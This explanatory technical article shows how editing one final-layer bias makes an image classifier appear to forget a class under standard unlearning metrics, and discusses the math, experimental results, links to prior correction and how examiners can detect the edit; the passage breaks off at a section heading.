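# Making a classifier appear to forget a class by editing its final-layer bias, and how to detect it

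## What does it mean for a classifier to forget a class?

An image classifier assigns each picture one label, or class, from a fixed list. Machine unlearning tries to remove something the classifier has learned without retraining it from the start. In class unlearning, the aim is to remove a whole class, such as a kind of animal, a product or a person's face. This is easy to fake, because lowering the bias for that class, a single number in the network's last layer, is enough to make the classifier stop predicting it while leaving everything the network learned about the class in place.

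Whether an examiner can detect the edit depends on what they can inspect. Predicted labels alone provide little evidence. An examiner who can read the last layer may find one bias far below the others, but ordinary retraining also lowers that bias. Comparing the parameters with a copy from before the edit is conclusive, because only one number differs. An examiner with access to the network's internal features can test more directly whether the class is still recognisable in them.

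### From picture to label

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, passes the pixels of an image $x$ through many layers and ends with a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x)$. In a well-trained network, pictures of one class end up with similar features and pictures of different classes with dissimilar ones. The classification head is a linear layer that turns those features into one score per class. The score of class $k$ is its logit:

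$$z_k(x) = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the product $w_k^\top \phi(x)$ is large when the image has the features that indicate class $k$. The last term, $b_k$, is the bias, a constant added to the score for class $k$ whatever the image shows. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, describe it as a baseline preference for the class. A high bias makes the classifier favor the class when an image is ambiguous, and a low enough bias stops it from choosing the class even for images that clearly belong to it.

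The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. The probabilities are then about 88% for cat, 12% for dog and under 1% for ship. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

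During training, the cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the network is on an image whose correct label is $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

For the cat photograph, the loss is 0.13. If the correct label were dog, it would be 2.13. Training repeatedly computes this loss on small batches of images and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. It sets the biases in the same way as the weights.

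Most experiments on this subject use three public image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small colour images, in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of images at 64 by 64 pixels. The usual network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network with about eleven million parameters, whose head is a single linear layer.

### Why anyone wants a class gone

In Europe, the best-known reason is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. According to a summary by the law firm Matheson, *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, chose this right for a joint action by 32 authorities because people exercise it often and it has led to many complaints.

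Most deletion requests concern a handful of records, but in face recognition a request can amount to deleting a class. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the Board commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, points out that some face recognition systems treat each person as a class, with that person's photographs as its training images. If the person asks for deletion, the system should no longer work for that class.

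How far the law applies to trained models is unsettled. Shrishak holds that erasure requires deleting both the data and its influence on the model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers in the field often read Article 17 as covering trained models, but that this reading is still open to debate. They also think it would be extreme to interpret the law as requiring a model built on thousands of people's data to be scrapped because one of them objects. Unlearning is attractive because it promises to remove that person's influence while keeping the model.

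Other reasons for forgetting a class have nothing to do with privacy. Its images may be mislabeled, outdated or tampered with, or a company's policy may now prohibit the class. How much forgetting is enough depends on the reason. A firm that wants a discontinued product out of its search results may be satisfied if the label stops appearing, but a person who asked for erasure has reason to want more.

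### The retrained model as reference

Class unlearning splits the training data in two. The forget data are all the images of the class to be removed, and the retained data are the rest. An unlearning method changes the original model, which was trained on both, until it resembles a model trained only on the retained data.

That comparison goes back to a definition in *Machine Unlearning* by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019). Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the images, so two runs on the same data give different parameters. The definition therefore compares distributions of models rather than single sets of parameters. Learning some data and then unlearning it should produce the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. Retraining from scratch on the retained data meets this definition by construction. It also gives the person who asked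 for deletion a kind of certificate, based on how the model was produced. The parameters alone could not provide this because, as Bourtoule and colleagues observe, the same data can produce different parameters and different data can produce similar ones.

A developer can't simply subtract the forget data from a finished network. Each training update builds on all the updates before it, so an early image affects every later update, and nobody has an efficient way to measure what a given image contributed. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the amount of retraining by dividing the training data among several separate models, so that a deletion means retraining only one of them. The developer has to set this up before training begins, so it doesn't help with a network that already exists.

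Full retraining is slow and requires the developer to still have the retained data. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, retraining ResNet-18 took eight times as long on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. The seven established unlearning methods they compared needed between 0.3% and 35% of the retraining time. This saving is the reason for using approximate unlearning, which adjusts the original model with the aim of getting close to the retrained one.

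Researchers in the field usually call retraining the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues put that name in quotation marks, and others dispute it on different grounds, but nearly everyone still uses retraining as the reference.

### Three measures taken from outside

Researchers commonly judge a class-unlearning method by its retained accuracy, its forget accuracy and the time it takes. Retained accuracy is the share of images from the retained classes that the model still labels correctly, and it should stay high. Forget accuracy is the same share for the forget class, and it should fall. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) compute both accuracies on held-out test images. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) compute them on the training images and add a separate test accuracy.

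The target values are those of the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, with one class to forget, Zheng and colleagues' original ResNet-18 had a retained accuracy of 95.53% and a forget accuracy of 93.20%. Their retrained model had a retained accuracy of 95.67% and a forget accuracy of zero, because no image in its training data carried the missing label and so the network did not learn to predict it.

This makes forget accuracy a much weaker test for a class than for a few individual images. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) tests both cases on CIFAR-10. When only a hundred images of a class were removed, the retrained model still labelled about 81% of them correctly, because it had many similar images to learn from. An unlearning method would have to match that figure, and an accuracy too far from it would reveal a difference from retraining. When the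 whole class was removed, the target was zero, which a method can reach in many ways.

Their comparison already included one such method, a baseline called "hiding", which deletes the class's row from the final layer and changes nothing else. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of retraining. Averaged over three runs, the error on the CIFAR-10 test set, including the forget class, was 21.0% with hiding and 21.1% with retraining. Both models got every image of the forget class wrong and every retained training image right. On a set of ten celebrities' faces, the test errors were 18.2% and 18.4%. Yet hiding left every parameter of the feature extractor unchanged. The bias edit, which Zheng and colleagues call BiasShift, makes an even smaller change to the same layer. They report that it also reduces forget accuracy to zero on all three image collections.

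Both results should be expected, because accuracy depends only on which label scores highest, and the time measures only how long the method takes to run. Two models that give the same labels have the same accuracies, even if their features differ.

*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) scores a method by how close its forget accuracy is to that of the retrained model, so a low value is not good in itself. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) also compares the full set of output probabilities on the forget data, which can reveal differences that are not visible in the top label. Both are improvements, but the target for forget accuracy on a deleted class is still zero, and comparing probabilities still tests only the model's outputs.

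### Apparent and real forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that reads handwritten digits. If its owner removes 9 from the list of possible answers, the network labels every picture of a 9 as some other digit, and forget accuracy is zero. But the feature extractor has not changed, so its features still distinguish nines from fours and sevens. Anyone who can obtain those features, along with some labelled pictures, can train a new linear classifier on them, called a linear probe, and recognise nines about as well as before.

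In apparent forgetting, the model no longer predicts the class, but its features still identify the class as well as they did originally. Real forgetting means that the features contain no more information about the class than those of a model retrained without it. If the forgotten class is the digit 9, the comparison is with a network trained only on 0 to 8. A probe can still identify nines to some extent from that network's features, because the network has learned about loops from the eights and straight strokes from the sevens. Real forgetting is therefore a matter of degree, and a method can fall anywhere between the original model and the retrained one.

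Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, also use "apparent" for forgetting that comes from the head. Other authors make similar but slightly different distinctions. Gao and colleagues call unlearning shallow when they evaluate outputs and deep when they evaluate features. Jeon and colleagues define weak unlearning as similarity of outputs, while strong unlearning requires the entire model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. Strong unlearning is stricter than real forgetting in the sense above, because a network's features could meet the standard for real forgetting while a number in its head still distinguished it from a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues, who write mainly about systems that generate text and images, separate removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs. By their definition,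 retraining counts as removal even if the new model can still infer what the missing data looked like.

The distinction matters in practice when someone releases more than the model's labels. A published model includes all its parameters, so anyone who downloads it can add the missing constant back to the bias. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) gives the example of a face service that deletes a person on request but still supplies face features to its customers. A customer with a few photographs of that person can train a classifier on the features and recognise the person again. Cai and colleagues found that features from retrained models allow this too, so they set a stricter requirement than real forgetting, that no linear probe should be able to recognise the class at all.

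## How does lowering one bias make a class disappear?

The bias edit replaces the forget class's bias $b_c$ with $b_c - \beta$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The class's logit therefore falls by exactly $\beta$ on every image, and no other logit changes:

$$z'_c(x) = z_c(x) - \beta, \qquad z'_k(x) = z_k(x) \quad \text{for } k \neq c$$

These two equations and the softmax function are enough to work out what the edited classifier will do, before running any experiment.

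### What the subtraction does to the probabilities

Under softmax, the probabilities of two classes stand in a ratio that depends only on the difference between their logits: $p_c/p_k = e^{z_c - z_k}$. This ratio is the odds of class $c$ against class $k$. Lowering $z_c$ by $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{-\beta}$, and the ratio between any two other classes $j$ and $k$ stays as it was:

$$\frac{p'_c(x)}{p'_k(x)} = e^{-\beta}\,\frac{p_c(x)}{p_k(x)}, \qquad \frac{p'_j(x)}{p'_k(x)} = \frac{p_j(x)}{p_k(x)}$$

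The factor is the same for every image and every rival class. For $\beta = 15$ it is about one in 3.3 million. The other classes take over the probability that $c$ loses, each in proportion to what it already had:

$$p'_k(x) = \frac{p_k(x)}{1 - (1 - e^{-\beta})\,p_c(x)}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes sees a photograph of a cat, and its owner then lowers the cat bias by 15.

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
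|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 9 | 0.952 | −6 | 0.000006 |
| dog | 6 | 0.047 | 6 | 0.982 |
| deer | 2 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.018 |

Before the edit, cat was 20 times as likely as dog, and afterwards dog is about 163,000 times as likely as cat. Dog remains 55 times as likely as deer, because the edit changed neither logit. The classifier now predicts dog with high confidence. Softmax probabilities must add up to one, so the classifier cannot indicate that the picture shows none of its classes.

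As $\beta$ grows, $e^{-\beta}$ approaches zero and the formula approaches a simple limit:

$$p'_k(x) \to \frac{p_k(x)}{1 - p_c(x)}$$

Logit masking sets the forget class's logit to minus infinity, which gives this limit exactly. Hatami and colleagues apply it while the classifier is running, without changing any stored parameter. With $\beta = 15$, the edited classifier in the example is within a few millionths of the masked one.

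### How large the constant has to be

In the cat example, a $\beta$ much smaller than 15 would have been enough to change the label. The label changes at $\beta = 3$, because cat's logit was originally 3 higher than dog's. With $\beta = 2$ the classifier still predicts "cat", at 73%. With $\beta = 4$ it predicts "dog" at 72%, and cat's probability is 27%.

In general, let $m(x)$ be the lead of the forget class over its strongest rival:

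$$m(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x)$$

The edited model predicts $c$ only when $m(x)$ is greater than $\beta$. Forget accuracy after the edit is therefore the share of the class's test images with a lead above $\beta$, and it reaches zero once $\beta$ exceeds the largest lead among them. Raising $\beta$ makes the model misclassify the most doubtful images first and the most typical ones last.

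On CIFAR-10, Hatami and colleagues substantially reduced forget accuracy in a five-layer convolutional network by changing only the forget class's bias. Zheng and colleagues both lowered and raised this bias in a ResNet-18 on the same dataset. As they lowered it, forget accuracy dropped quickly to zero while retained accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. When they raised it far enough, the network began to classify images of other classes as the forget class. This also follows from the equations, since a positive shift multiplies the odds of $c$ on every image, including images of other classes.

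A constant that works on a test set may not work on every possible image. Someone could construct an image that resembles the class more strongly than any photograph does, with a lead above $\beta$. The owner can guard against this by choosing a much larger constant, which does not reduce accuracy on the retained classes.

### Why the retained classes do not suffer

Most unlearning methods risk lowering accuracy on the classes they are supposed to keep, but the bias edit can't lower it. To prove this, we consider any image whose correct label $y$ is a retained class, ignoring exact ties.

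If the original model labelled the image correctly, $z_y$ was the highest logit. The edit lowers only $z_c$, so $z_y$ is still the highest and the label is still correct. If the original model chose a wrong retained class, that class's logit also remains the highest, so the error remains. The label can change only for images that the original model mistook for the forget class. After the edit, the model gives them the label of the class that had the second-highest logit, which is sometimes the right one.

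So lowering the bias corrects some wrong labels on retained images without changing any correct ones. Accuracy on retained images can rise by at most the share of them that the original model had assigned to the forget class. The same argument covers several forget classes at once.

Experiments are consistent with the proof. Hatami and colleagues tested logit masking on three kinds of network and four datasets (the three used by Zheng and colleagues, plus MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits), removing either one class or several. Retained accuracy rose in all 24 combinations. Most gains were small, but masking two CIFAR-10 classes raised the retained accuracy of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 74.44% to 82.49%. In 20 of the 24 combinations, the masked model also had higher retained accuracy than the retrained one.

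Part of this gain comes from the task getting easier. In another experiment, Hatami and colleagues masked the ten CIFAR-10 classes one after another until only "truck" was left. Retained accuracy was 89.5% after the first class was masked and 100% after the ninth, when the classifier had no other answer to give. It dipped slightly along the way, for instance to 89.3% after the second class. These dips don't contradict the proof, which compares accuracy on the same images before and after masking, whereas each new removal also takes a class out of the average.

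### The BiasShift results

Zheng and colleagues tested the bias edit to see how well it scored on the usual measures, and did not propose it as a way to protect privacy. They trained ResNet-18 on each of three datasets, subtracted a constant from the biases of one or three classes, and measured accuracy on the test images. Arrows in the table point from the original model to the edited one, and accuracies are percentages.

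| Dataset | Classes removed | $\beta$ | Retained accuracy | Retained accuracy, retrained model | Forget accuracy | Time for the edit | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 15 | 95.53 → 96.14 | 95.67 | 93.20 → 0 | 0.018 s | 1,972 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 15 | 96.20 → 97.21 | 97.22 | 92.70 → 0 | 0.016 s | 1,890 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 25 | 76.49 → 76.56 | 77.18 | 76.00 → 0 | 0.020 s | 2,088 s |
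| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 20 | 77.41 → 77.73 | 78.01 | 70.33 → 0 | 0.016 s | 1,962 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 10 | 65.18 → 65.26 | 66.36 | 52.00 → 0 | 0.027 s | 15,776 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3 | 15 | 65.06 → 65.42 | 66.73 | 52.66 → 0 | 0.030 s | 15,699 s |

Retained accuracy rises in every row, as it must. The size of the gain depends on how many retained images the original model mistook for the forget class. On CIFAR-10, with one class removed, the gain is about 55 of the 9,000 retained test images. On CIFAR-100 it is about 7 of 9,900, because fewer images are mistaken for one class among a hundred than for one among ten.

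For Tiny-ImageNet, the paper lists $\beta$ values of 10 and 15, but the scores it gives elsewhere for the edited models' biases correspond to a shift of about 25. This discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracies as long as the shift was larger than every lead. The edit times cover only changing the stored numbers, not loading the model. By this measure, the edit on CIFAR-10 was roughly 110,000 times as fast as retraining.

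In five of the six settings, BiasShift had higher retained accuracy than all seven established methods that Zheng and colleagues compared. In the sixth, Tiny-ImageNet with one class removed, two methods beat it by at most 0.25 percentage points. Only one of the seven, SCRUB, also reached a forget accuracy of zero every time. SCRUB trains the network to move away from the original model's outputs on the forget data while staying close to them on the retained data. On CIFAR-10, it took about five minutes to remove one class.

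Retraining parts of the network can reduce retained accuracy, which the method then has to recover. The bias edit can only raise retained accuracy from the original model's level, so a ranking by these three measures will tend to put it near the top.

### Undoing the edit

Adding $\beta$ back to the bias restores the original model, apart from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, which most networks use, the rounding error is less than a millionth of a logit when $\beta$ is 15.

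Someone who doesn't know $\beta$ can approximately restore the class's original bias by setting it to the average of the other classes' biases. In Zheng and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 network, the forget class's bias differed from that average by only about 0.03. An error this small changes the predicted label only for images whose top two classes are almost tied.

A low bias can hide some of what a network has learned about a class. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one that recognised handwritten digits. They left every 3 out of the small network's training images. It still learned a lot about threes, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits reflected how much each image resembled a 3. But it misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test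 set, mostly because training without threes had left its bias for that digit much too low. When they raised this one bias by 3.5, the number of misread threes fell to 14.

The correction slightly increased errors on the other nine digits, from 73 to 95, because the classifier now labeled some of those digits as threes. Raising one class's bias can only hurt accuracy on the others, for the same reason that lowering it can only help retained accuracy.

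### The edit as a change of prior

Statisticians have used the same operation for decades for a different purpose. Before looking at an image, one can say how common each class is. This is the class's prior probability, or prior, written $\pi_k$. Bayes' rule combines it with the probability that a member of the class would look like the image in question:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(x \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)}$$

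A classifier picks up the priors of its training data, and they may be wrong for the place where people use it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the example of a medical study that recruits as many sick people as healthy ones. A classifier trained on that sample treats the disease as if half the population had it. If the true priors $\pi'_k$ are known, nobody has to train it again. Each output only needs to be multiplied by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, and the results rescaled to add up to one:

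$$p'(k \mid x) = \frac{(\pi'_k/\pi_k)\; p(k \mid x)}{\sum_j (\pi'_j/\pi_j)\; p(j \mid x)}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a patient a 90% probability of having the disease, but only one person in a hundred has it. The weight for "sick" is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the weight for "healthy" is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so the corrected probability is about 8%. Lowering the disease's logit by 4.6 would have the same effect.

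The bias edit is this formula with a weight of $e^{-\beta}$ for the forget class and equal weights for all the others. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the data, so subtracting 15 from a class's bias gives the output that would be appropriate if that class made up about one image in 29 million. Logit masking is equivalent to setting the class's prior to zero.

Saerens and colleagues state that the correction assumes only the frequencies of the classes have changed, and members of each class look the same as before. When this holds, the correction can improve accuracy considerably. They trained a small network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested it on data in which one class made up only 10%. Correcting for the true priors raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

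More recent work applies the idea to image networks trained on very uneven data. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract from each logit a multiple of the logarithm of the class's frequency, so that the network predicts rare classes more often. They test this on several datasets, including a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class is 100 times as frequent as the rarest. With a multiple of one, the adjustment raises the rarest class's logit by 4.6 relative to that of the most common class. This is equivalent to editing every class's bias at once, usually to make the network recognize neglected classes rather than appear to forget one.

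Hinton and colleagues also corrected for class priors by lowering biases. They trained a small network as before, but only on pictures of sevens and eights, and it misclassified 47.3% of the test digits. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 cut the error to 13.2%.

Menon and colleagues compare their method, which adds a constant to each class's logit, with one that rescales the class's weights. Without a bias term, rescaling multiplies the logit by a positive factor, so it can't raise a negative logit above a positive one, whereas adding a large enough constant can. Similarly, setting a class's weights to zero may not suppress it on every image. Its logit then equals its bias, which is often close to zero, and the classifier still predicts it whenever all the other logits are lower. Lowering the bias far enough suppresses the class on those images too.

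### Why the result looks like retraining

The limit of the bias edit, $p_k(x)/(1 - p_c(x))$, also has a meaning of its own. It is the probability that the image belongs to class $k$, given that it does not belong to class $c$:

$$p(k \mid x,\; y \neq c) = \frac{p(k \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)}$$

A model trained only on the retained classes learns to estimate the probability of each class given that the image does not belong to $c$, because none of its training images do. If the original model's probabilities were exactly right, masking the forget class would therefore turn them into the outputs of a perfect retrained model. Comparing the two models' probabilities would then reveal no difference, even though the edit had left the original model's features unchanged.

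At least one published method trains a network to produce these outputs. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that an unlearned model should give the forget class a probability of zero and keep the proportions among the remaining classes. The method masks the original model's output, rescales it, and trains the network to reproduce the result on images of the forget class. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are equal. The original model with the forget class's logit masked therefore has a loss of zero before any training. Training may change the features, but the loss gives no reason to prefer the trained network to the masked one.

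Real networks depart from the ideal for at least two reasons. First, their probabilities are often badly calibrated. For example, when they give images a 90% probability of belonging to a class, fewer than 90% of those images may actually belong to it. Menon and colleagues point out that one may need to correct this before adjusting the logits. The second problem affects images of the forget class. For a cat picture, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of "cat". If that probability is 99.99%, the division of the remaining 0.01% between dog and deer hardly matters during training, but it determines the entire output after masking.

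A retrained network was never trained on cats, so it has to extrapolate on the same pictures, and it may do so differently. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 retrained without the frog class of CIFAR-10 assigned frogs to a few classes much more heavily than a proportional division would. Tilting the original model's probabilities further towards some of the classes gave a better match to the retrained model.

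Forget accuracy doesn't measure such differences, because any label other than "frog" counts as forgetting. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) compares a logit mask with its own method, which weakens the units that respond most strongly to the forget class. On the standard evaluation, the mask was as close to retraining as any method tested.

### Linear filtration, an earlier edit of the last layer

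Researchers were removing classes by editing only the last layer well before BiasShift. *Machine Unlearning: Linear Filtration for Logit-based Classifiers* (Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer, 2020) was written with systems such as face recognition in mind. Its baseline, called naive unlearning, removes the class's output from the classifier. This is equivalent to permanently masking the class's logit, and is the same operation as the "hiding" baseline of Golatkar and colleagues.

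Baumhauer and colleagues suspected that this leaves a trace in the raw logits, with unnaturally low scores for everyone else when the network is given an image of the removed person. Their remedy, linear filtration, starts by averaging the logits over some images of each class, which gives one list of average scores per class. They then choose a more natural-looking list for the forget class and calculate the linear transformation that replaces the old list with the new one. The transformation leaves the retained classes' averages unchanged, apart from dropping the deleted class's score. Multiplying the classification head's weights by this transformation builds the filter into the model, and the owner can then delete the old head. About ten images per class are enough for most of the benefit.

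The version they recommend, called normalisation, shifts all the remaining scores by the same amount, which keeps the differences between them and makes their average typical of the other classes.

To test it, they trained 100 small networks on all of CIFAR-10 and another 100 without the airplane class. They removed the class from the first 100, then used a second classifier to predict, from the logits for a single image, which group a network came from. They scored this classifier on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). On airplane images, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.609 after naive unlearning, meaning it was right about 80% of the time, and 0.146 after normalisation. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. On MNIST the score fell less, from 0.593 to 0.327.

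The improvement disappears as soon as the logits become probabilities. Working through the definition shows that normalisation differs from naive unlearning only by a number added equally to all the remaining logits of an image:

$$z^{\text{norm}}_k(x) = z^{\text{naive}}_k(x) + s\,t(x)$$

Here $s$ is the chosen shift and $t(x)$ measures how strongly the forget class's average appears in the image's logits. Neither depends on $k$, so softmax cancels the added term, and the filtered and masked models give identical probabilities and labels. In the experiments, normalisation changed none of the labels. Only someone who can read the raw logits could tell the two models apart.

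This also gives a second comparison between masking and retraining. Baumhauer and colleagues found that the average probabilities for airplane images after normalisation closely matched those of the retrained networks, so the same must be true of simple masking. The match is closer than the one *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* found for frogs. However, Baumhauer and colleagues' networks were much weaker, with an accuracy of about 69%, and class averages can match even when predictions for individual images differ.

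## Why does training lower the bias of an absent class by itself?

Ordinary training also lowers the bias of a class when the training data contain no images of it, even if the developer doesn't intend to suppress the class through the last layer. This happens when a developer retrains a network without the forget class, or fine-tunes it, which here means continuing to train the original model on the retained data alone. Both are standard ways to make a network forget a class.

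### The gradient of a bias

Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss splits it into two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -z_y(x) + \log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss grows as that logit rises. The second term contributes $p_k$ for every class $k$, because its derivative is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The first term contributes −1, but only for the correct class. Raising a bias raises the class's logit by the same amount, so the bias has the same gradient as the logit:

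$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k & \text{if } k \neq y \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent moves each parameter against its gradient, by a distance proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. One image therefore raises the bias of its own class by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and lowers the bias of every other class by $\eta p_k$. Over a batch of images, the average change is

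$$\Delta b_k = \eta\,(q_k - \bar{p}_k)$$

where $q_k$ is the share of images in the batch that belong to class $k$ and $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability that the network gives to that class. When a class is present in the data, its bias settles once the two are equal. An absent class has a share of zero, so its bias changes by $-\eta\bar{p}_c$, which is negative at every step. The fall slows down as the probability approaches zero. It never quite stops, because no finite bias makes the probability exactly zero.

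The bias gradients for any image sum to zero, because the probabilities sum to one and the formula subtracts one from the probability of the labeled class. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the sum of the biases constant, so when the absent class's bias falls, the retained classes' biases rise by the same total amount.

### A few steps in numbers

Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and deer, and its owner trains it on equal numbers of dogs and deer but no cats. We set all the features to zero so that only the biases affect the logits. The biases start at zero, and the learning rate is 1, which is much higher than usual but keeps the arithmetic simple.

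At the first step, each class has a probability of one third, so the cat bias falls by 0.333. Dogs make up half the batch, so the dog bias rises by 0.5 − 0.333 = 0.167, and the deer bias rises by the same amount.

| Step | Probability of cat before the step | Cat bias after the step | Dog and deer biases after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.233 | −0.566 | 0.283 |
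| 3 | 0.176 | −0.742 | 0.371 |
| 4 | 0.141 | −0.883 | 0.442 |
| 10 | 0.063 | −1.399 | 0.699 |

After 100 steps the cat bias is about −2.9, and after 1,000 steps it is about −4.4. The last 900 steps lower it by roughly as much as the first twelve did. Once the predicted probability of cat is small, the bias falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in training lowers it by the same amount. Even a very long run would leave the bias far above the −15 that a deliberate edit can produce.

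### The weights fall too

Zheng and colleagues, who use this gradient to explain why forgotten classes end up with low biases, contrast it with the gradient of the class's weights:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \begin{cases} (p_k - 1)\,\phi(x) & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k\,\phi(x) & \text{if } k \neq y \end{cases}$$

The gradient for a class's weights is the same factor as for its bias, multiplied by the image's features. A weight can therefore rise on one image and fall on the next, depending on what each image shows. The paper concludes that changing the bias is the more direct way to suppress a class, because it shifts the class's score by the same amount for every input.

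The contrast is weaker in the network they test. The features of a ResNet-18 are averages of values that the network has already cut off at zero, so none of them is negative. For an absent class, every weight then either falls or stays where it is. A single training step on an image $x$ changes the absent class's logit on some other image $x'$ by

$$\Delta z_c(x') = -\eta\,p_c(x)\,\big(\phi(x)^\top \phi(x') + 1\big)$$

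if we ignore changes in the feature extractor. The 1 is the contribution of the bias and the product of the two feature lists is the contribution of the weights. With 512 features, that product can easily be much larger than 1, and then the weights do most of the lowering. They lower the score most on images that resemble the training images, whereas the bias lowers it equally on all of them.

As the weights reduce the class's probability on the training images, they also reduce the gradient that pushes the bias down. The bias should therefore fall less in a real network than in the example with zero features.

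### How far the bias falls in practice

Zheng and colleagues removed classes 3, 4 and 5 of CIFAR-10 (cats, deer and dogs) and compared three ResNet-18 models: the original, one retrained from scratch on the other seven classes, and one fine-tuned on those seven classes. Both retraining and fine-tuning left the three missing classes with lower biases than the retained ones, as expected from the gradient.

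The biases of the three absent classes drifted in the expected direction, but only slightly, with a bias gap of about 0.19 after retraining and 0.10 after fine-tuning. A gap of 0.10 reduces the odds of a class by about 9%, which changes the label only when the top two classes are almost tied. Yet fine-tuning reduced forget accuracy from 92.7% to zero, so nearly all of that fall must have come from changes in the weights and the features.

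The starting point affects how far the bias falls. A network with random parameters gives every class a similar probability, so training lowers an absent class's bias fastest at the beginning. A trained network already gives "cat" a low probability on most pictures of ships and trucks, so fine-tuning on them lowers the "cat" bias more slowly. This fits the smaller gap after fine-tuning, although the two runs also differed in length.

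*Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) shows how little a bias may move in a network that already fits its data. In the experiment, trained classifiers were fine-tuned for 60 steps on batches with an altered class balance. Correcting the outputs for the new balance would have raised the target class's log-odds by 0.75 on every image, but the class's bias rose by only about 0.0002. The networks already recognised most of the images in these batches, so the average probability they gave the class, about 19%, was almost equal to its share of the images, and the bias had hardly any gradient. The run was short and the class remained present, but the same formula applies to a class that disappears.

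Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every parameter towards zero, also limits the fall if the developer applies it to the biases. With a decay strength of $\lambda$, the downward push and the upward pull balance when

$$\bar{p}_c = \lambda\,|b_c|$$

In the three-class example, a typical weight decay strength of 0.0002 would hold the cat bias at about −4.25 however long training continued. If the weights have already made the class very improbable, weight decay can outweigh the loss gradient, and the bias moves back up towards zero.

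The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also affects how far the bias falls. Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small but steady gradient can produce a step almost as large as a big one would. With Adam, the bias of an absent class can keep falling after it would have nearly stopped under plain gradient descent, and the sum of the biases no longer stays constant.

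### The missing digit

The drift can be large enough to make a network misread images that it would otherwise recognise. For example, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a small network trained without any threes recognised most of them once the researchers raised that digit's bias. It then made 109 errors on the whole test set, compared with 74 for a small network trained on all ten digits.

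Because the small network learned from a large network's outputs, the gradient differed slightly from the one above. For each logit, it is proportional to the small network's probability minus the large network's, so the target for "3" on a picture of an 8 is a small positive number rather than zero. The bias should stop falling once the two networks give "3" the same probability on average. But all the training images were of other digits, on which "3" should score low, so a low bias fit them well, and the data had no threes to push it back up.

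The same reasoning explains why the biases for 7 and 8 came out too high in the run that used only those two digits.

Two things limit what the experiment implies for unlearning. Hinton and colleagues chose the correction of 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, so someone without labelled threes could not have found it this way. Also, the small network learned to recognise threes from a large network that had trained on them. A network retrained on ordinary labels without the class has no such source, so raising its bias for the class would make it predict the class more often, but there is no reason to expect it to be right nearly as often as the small network was.

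### Networks that learn classes in stages

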